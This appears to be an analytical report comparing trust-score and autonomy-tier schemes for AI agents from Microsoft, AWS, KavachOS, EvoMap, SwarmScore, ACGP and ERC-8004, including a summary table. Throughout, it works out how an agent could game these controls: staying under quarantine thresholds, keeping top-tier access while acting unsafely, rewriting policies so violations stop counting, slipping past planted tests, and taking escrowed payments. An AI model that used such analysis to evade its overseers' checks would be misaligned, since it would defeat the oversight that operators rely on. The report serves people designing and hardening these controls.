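The documents differ most on how quickly an inactive agent loses its standing. In the 2026 draft, the score falls by two points for every hour without a positive signal. An agent with a perfect score that is idle from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday drops to 874 points and loses the top tier. In the calibration guide, the score starts to fall only after a week of inactivity, and then by two points a day, so the same agent would keep its tier for 57 days.

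Recovery speeds also vary. A diagram on the package page for AgentMesh, the toolkit's trust component, shows one compliant task raising an agent's score by 18 points, from 820 to 838. At that rate, one task would offset a violation that takes two days to repair under the guide.

The toolkit can also temporarily suspend, or "quarantine", an agent. By default, the 2025 draft calls for this after 20 failed tool calls in a row, 10 denied requests for tools or data the agent has no permission to use, or more than 100 calls in a minute. The suspension ends automatically after 15 minutes, and the counts of failures and denials reset to zero. An agent could therefore try forbidden tools nine times without being suspended, and the tenth attempt would suspend it for 15 minutes.

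In the calibration guide, quarantine is by far the heaviest penalty. A person has to reinstate the agent, which returns with a score of 300. Getting back to 900 would take 60 days at 10 points a day, or 12 days at the guide's maximum of 50. An agent near the top would have strong reasons to avoid quarantine, if the software enforces it. Microsoft's reference version of the component that limits what agents can run does not yet do so, according to the company's draft *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026).

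### Permissions at the top of Microsoft's scale

The tutorial's sample policy has a rule that allows agents in the top tier unconditionally. This rule has the highest priority, and the example code stops at the first matching rule, so a top-tier agent never triggers the warning about long chains of delegation. If an operator added a lower-priority rule banning a tool, the ban would not apply to top-tier agents either.

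When the policy engine allows a request, the example code runs it and records a success if it succeeds. An action that would have counted as a violation for an agent scoring 890 can therefore raise the score of an agent at 910. Rate limits and quarantine still apply because the code checks them first, but the probability of detecting anything else the engine would have caught drops to zero at the top.

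How an agent could use that freedom depends on which document the operator follows. In a Microsoft blog post, *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), an agent with a score of 900 gets full system access, including the ability to change policies. It can then change them so that its later actions don't count as violations, which makes a points penalty of any size unlikely to deter it.

The execution-control draft is much stricter. Its checks depend on how much harm an action could do. No score gives an agent the highest level of access, which requires sign-off from a human engineer. The next level covers actions that nobody can undo, and it requires consensus and a score above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. If that score is the trust score divided by 1,000, an agent loses this level at its third violation in a row, under both the guide and the tutorial. It can get the level back for up to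 an hour if its score is at least 0.85 and its sponsor approves.

The blog post also describes a safety floor that applies whatever the agent's overall score. If more than 1% of an agent's actions violate policy, the toolkit restricts what the agent can do until it recovers. This would restrict the agent that breaks a policy in every third task, which the moving average alone would leave in the top tier. Operators can change this setting, and the post warns that they must review the toolkit's sample policies before relying on them.

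### Why AWS keeps safety out of the average

A safety floor is central to the design in AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*. An agent's score, from 0 to 100, is a weighted average over its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, efficiency for 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each. An agent in the top tier, which starts at 91, has full access, and people review its actions only afterwards.

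Under the average alone, such an agent could do a great deal of damage. AWS does not say how it marks each action for safety, but if each one simply passes or fails, a failure takes off 20/50, or 0.4 points. An agent that is otherwise perfect would still have 91.2 points after 22 failures, so it could act unsafely in 44% of its actions and keep full access. It would lose the tier at the 23rd failure, when its score drops to 90.8, or at the 12th if every unsafe action also failed on compliance.

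AWS therefore demotes an agent immediately when its safety score falls below a floor, even if its total is high. The post doesn't specify the floor. With pass-or-fail marking, a floor of 90% would demote the agent at its sixth failure in 50 actions, a floor of 95% at its third, and any floor above 98% at its first. The operator decides how many failures to tolerate, and good marks for efficiency or accuracy don't raise that number.

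The floor can protect an operator even if the agent doesn't care about its score. Demotion takes tools away from the agent, and AWS also replaces the running version with the last one known to be stable.

To return to the top tier, AWS requires a demoted agent to reach a score of 96, five points above the tier's threshold of 91, and stay above 96 for a full window of 50 actions. The five-point margin stops an agent near the boundary from moving in and out of the tier, and the wait increases the loss from demotion. With a discount factor of 0.99 per action, an agent that loses the top tier for 50 actions loses about 39 times the value of one action's access. Under Microsoft's tutorial, where one clean task is enough to return, the agent loses about one action's access.

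This rule may have a gap. An agent that AWS demotes for six safety failures still has a total of 97.6, and its total may have stayed above 96 throughout the last 50 actions. It could then qualify for promotion straight away, unless the count restarts at demotion or the agent must also clear the safety floor.

### Test cases the agent can't recognize

Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards works only if someone notices what went wrong. AWS mixes a small share of planted test cases into an agent's normal work. For each test case, the operator knows in advance which tools the agent should call, in what order, and which it must not use, so the system can detect a mistake without waiting for a customer to complain.

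Suppose 2% of tasks are planted tests, and an agent misbehaves in 10% of its tasks without being able to tell which ones are tests. Each task then has a 0.2% chance of exposing it, and the chance that the tests expose it within 1,000 tasks is about 86%. Planted tests are much worse at deterring a single violation. If they are the only check, an agent that cheats once has a 2% chance of doing so in a test, so the loss after detection would have to be at least 50 times the potential gain to deter it. Planted tests also reveal little about how an agent would respond to a rare, very profitable temptation unless some of them appear to offer one.

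Planted cases are more useful at the top tier because people's rejections of an agent's proposed actions provide less information there. AWS caps an agent's safety score according to how often people reject its proposals, so a 30% rejection rate caps the score at 70. But an agent with full access doesn't need approval before it acts, so people may have few proposals left to reject. Automated filters still check every tool call at every tier.

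AWS also tests each new version of an agent's prompt, configuration or tools before release, and blocks the version if the agent makes even one unauthorized tool call in the adversarial tests. This reduces the risk that an agent keeps a top score after a change that makes it less safe.

### What the limits apply to in smaller schemes

An agent in KavachOS starts with a trust score of 50 and gains one point for every 100 allowed calls, up to 25 points. It can gain another 10 for age, so its highest possible score is 85 if the age bonuses work as they do in the documentation's example. The top level requires 95 by default, so no agent can reach it.

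The five-point penalty for a denied request rises to 15 if the request looks like an attempt to gain extra privileges. An agent at 85 falls out of the range for "trusted" agents at its sixth ordinary denial. Once it has all 25 points for good calls, further good conduct can't make up for a denial. The documentation doesn't mention old denials expiring, so they add up over time. If 0.1% of an honest agent's requests are denied, its score falls from 85 to 35 after 10,000 calls. The score also counts a harmful call as good conduct if the permission system allows it.

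EvoMap caps the total score at 100 and applies two kinds of penalty. One depends on the share of a publisher's work that the network later withdraws. For a publisher with a perfect record, one withdrawal takes off about 1.7 points if it has 30 published items, but only 0.05 if it has 1,000. The other penalty, for quarantines, does not shrink as the record grows. A first quarantine takes off 5 points, a second within 30 days takes off 15, and a third within 90 days takes off 30. Three in quick succession would take a publisher from 100 to 50, which is too low for the largest bounties.

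These penalties fade by 3% a day, whether or not the publisher does any good work, so about two points of a 30-point penalty remain after 90 days. Most strong publishers score below the maximum, which leaves them less room to absorb a penalty. EvoMap's example of a top publisher scores about 85, and two quarantines in quick succession would take it to 65.

*SwarmScore V1* (Stone, 2026), a proposed standard for agent marketplaces, limits the credit for volume. The draft, which expired in September 2026, gives an agent up to 400 points for browser tasks and 600 for paid transactions, based on its success rates over 90 days. Volume stops adding credit at 100 tasks and 50 transactions. If an agent with otherwise full marks has exactly 50 transactions, each failure takes off 12 points, and the 13th drops it below 850, where the "Elite" tier starts. With 500 transactions, each failure takes off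 only a point or two, and the agent keeps the tier through 125 failures, so in both cases it can fail in about a quarter of its transactions and remain Elite.

The score also determines how much of a payment the marketplace holds back until the agent delivers. The share falls as the score rises, reaching its minimum of 25% at a score of about 938 and staying there up to 1,000. On a $1,000 order, an agent at the top gets $750 immediately, while an agent with a score of 0 gets nothing until it delivers. If the marketplace's dispute process can't recover the money, an agent is most tempted to disappear with it at the top scores, where one more failure changes its terms least. The planned second version of SwarmScore would add a safety score based on covert test prompts, similar to AWS's planted cases.

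ACGP's *Trust System* closely resembles the ladder with a five-step penalty. A good result adds 0.01 to an agent's score and a poor result subtracts 0.05. The top band runs from 0.9 to 1. An agent with a score of 1 drops out of the band after three poor results in a row, but it can produce one poor result in every six and stay in the band indefinitely.

### Standards that leave the formula open

ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for agent reviews, doesn't set a formula for turning reviews into a score, so it has no ceiling or penalty of its own. If an agent has 98 good reviews followed by 2 bad ones, a marketplace that averages them all gives it 0.98, while one that uses a moving average with $\alpha = 0.9$ gives it about 0.81. If both marketplaces require 0.95 for their top tier, the agent keeps full access at the first and loses it at the second. To predict how a violation would affect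 its access, an agent has to know which marketplaces will use its record and how each one calculates a score.

Hood (2026) takes a similar approach in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, a draft for a different network standard. The agent's identity record carries a trust score that outside providers calculate, much as credit agencies rate borrowers.

The table compares the schemes that give a formula. It assumes that the agent starts with the highest score it can reach and that only the penalty described changes that score.

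| Scheme | Maximum | Loss from one violation at the top | Violations needed to lose the tier | Recovery | Checks at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, calibration guide | 1,000 | 17.5 | 6 | 10 points a day, with at least 7 days before promotion | Full access, with score thresholds for each type of action |
| Microsoft, tutorial | 1,000 | 25 | 5 in a row | Back in the tier after one clean task | Sample rule allows all requests, but rate limits and quarantine apply |
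| AWS | 100 | 0.4 for a safety failure | 23 in 50 actions by the average alone, fewer with the safety floor | Above 96 for 50 actions | Automated filters, planted cases and later review |
| KavachOS | 85 in practice | 5, or 15 for an attempt to gain privileges | 6 denials to fall below 60 | None once credit for good calls is full | Permission check on each call |
| EvoMap | 100 | 5 for a first quarantine | 3 quarantines in quick succession to fall below 80 | Penalties fade by 3% a day | Network accepts self-reported figures in full |
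| Stone, SwarmScore | 1,000 | 12 with 50 transactions | 13 of 50 transactions | Failures drop out after 90 days | Marketplace holds 25% of payment until delivery |
| ACGP | 1 | 0.05 | 3 in a row | 5 good results for each poor one | Less oversight and more autonomy |
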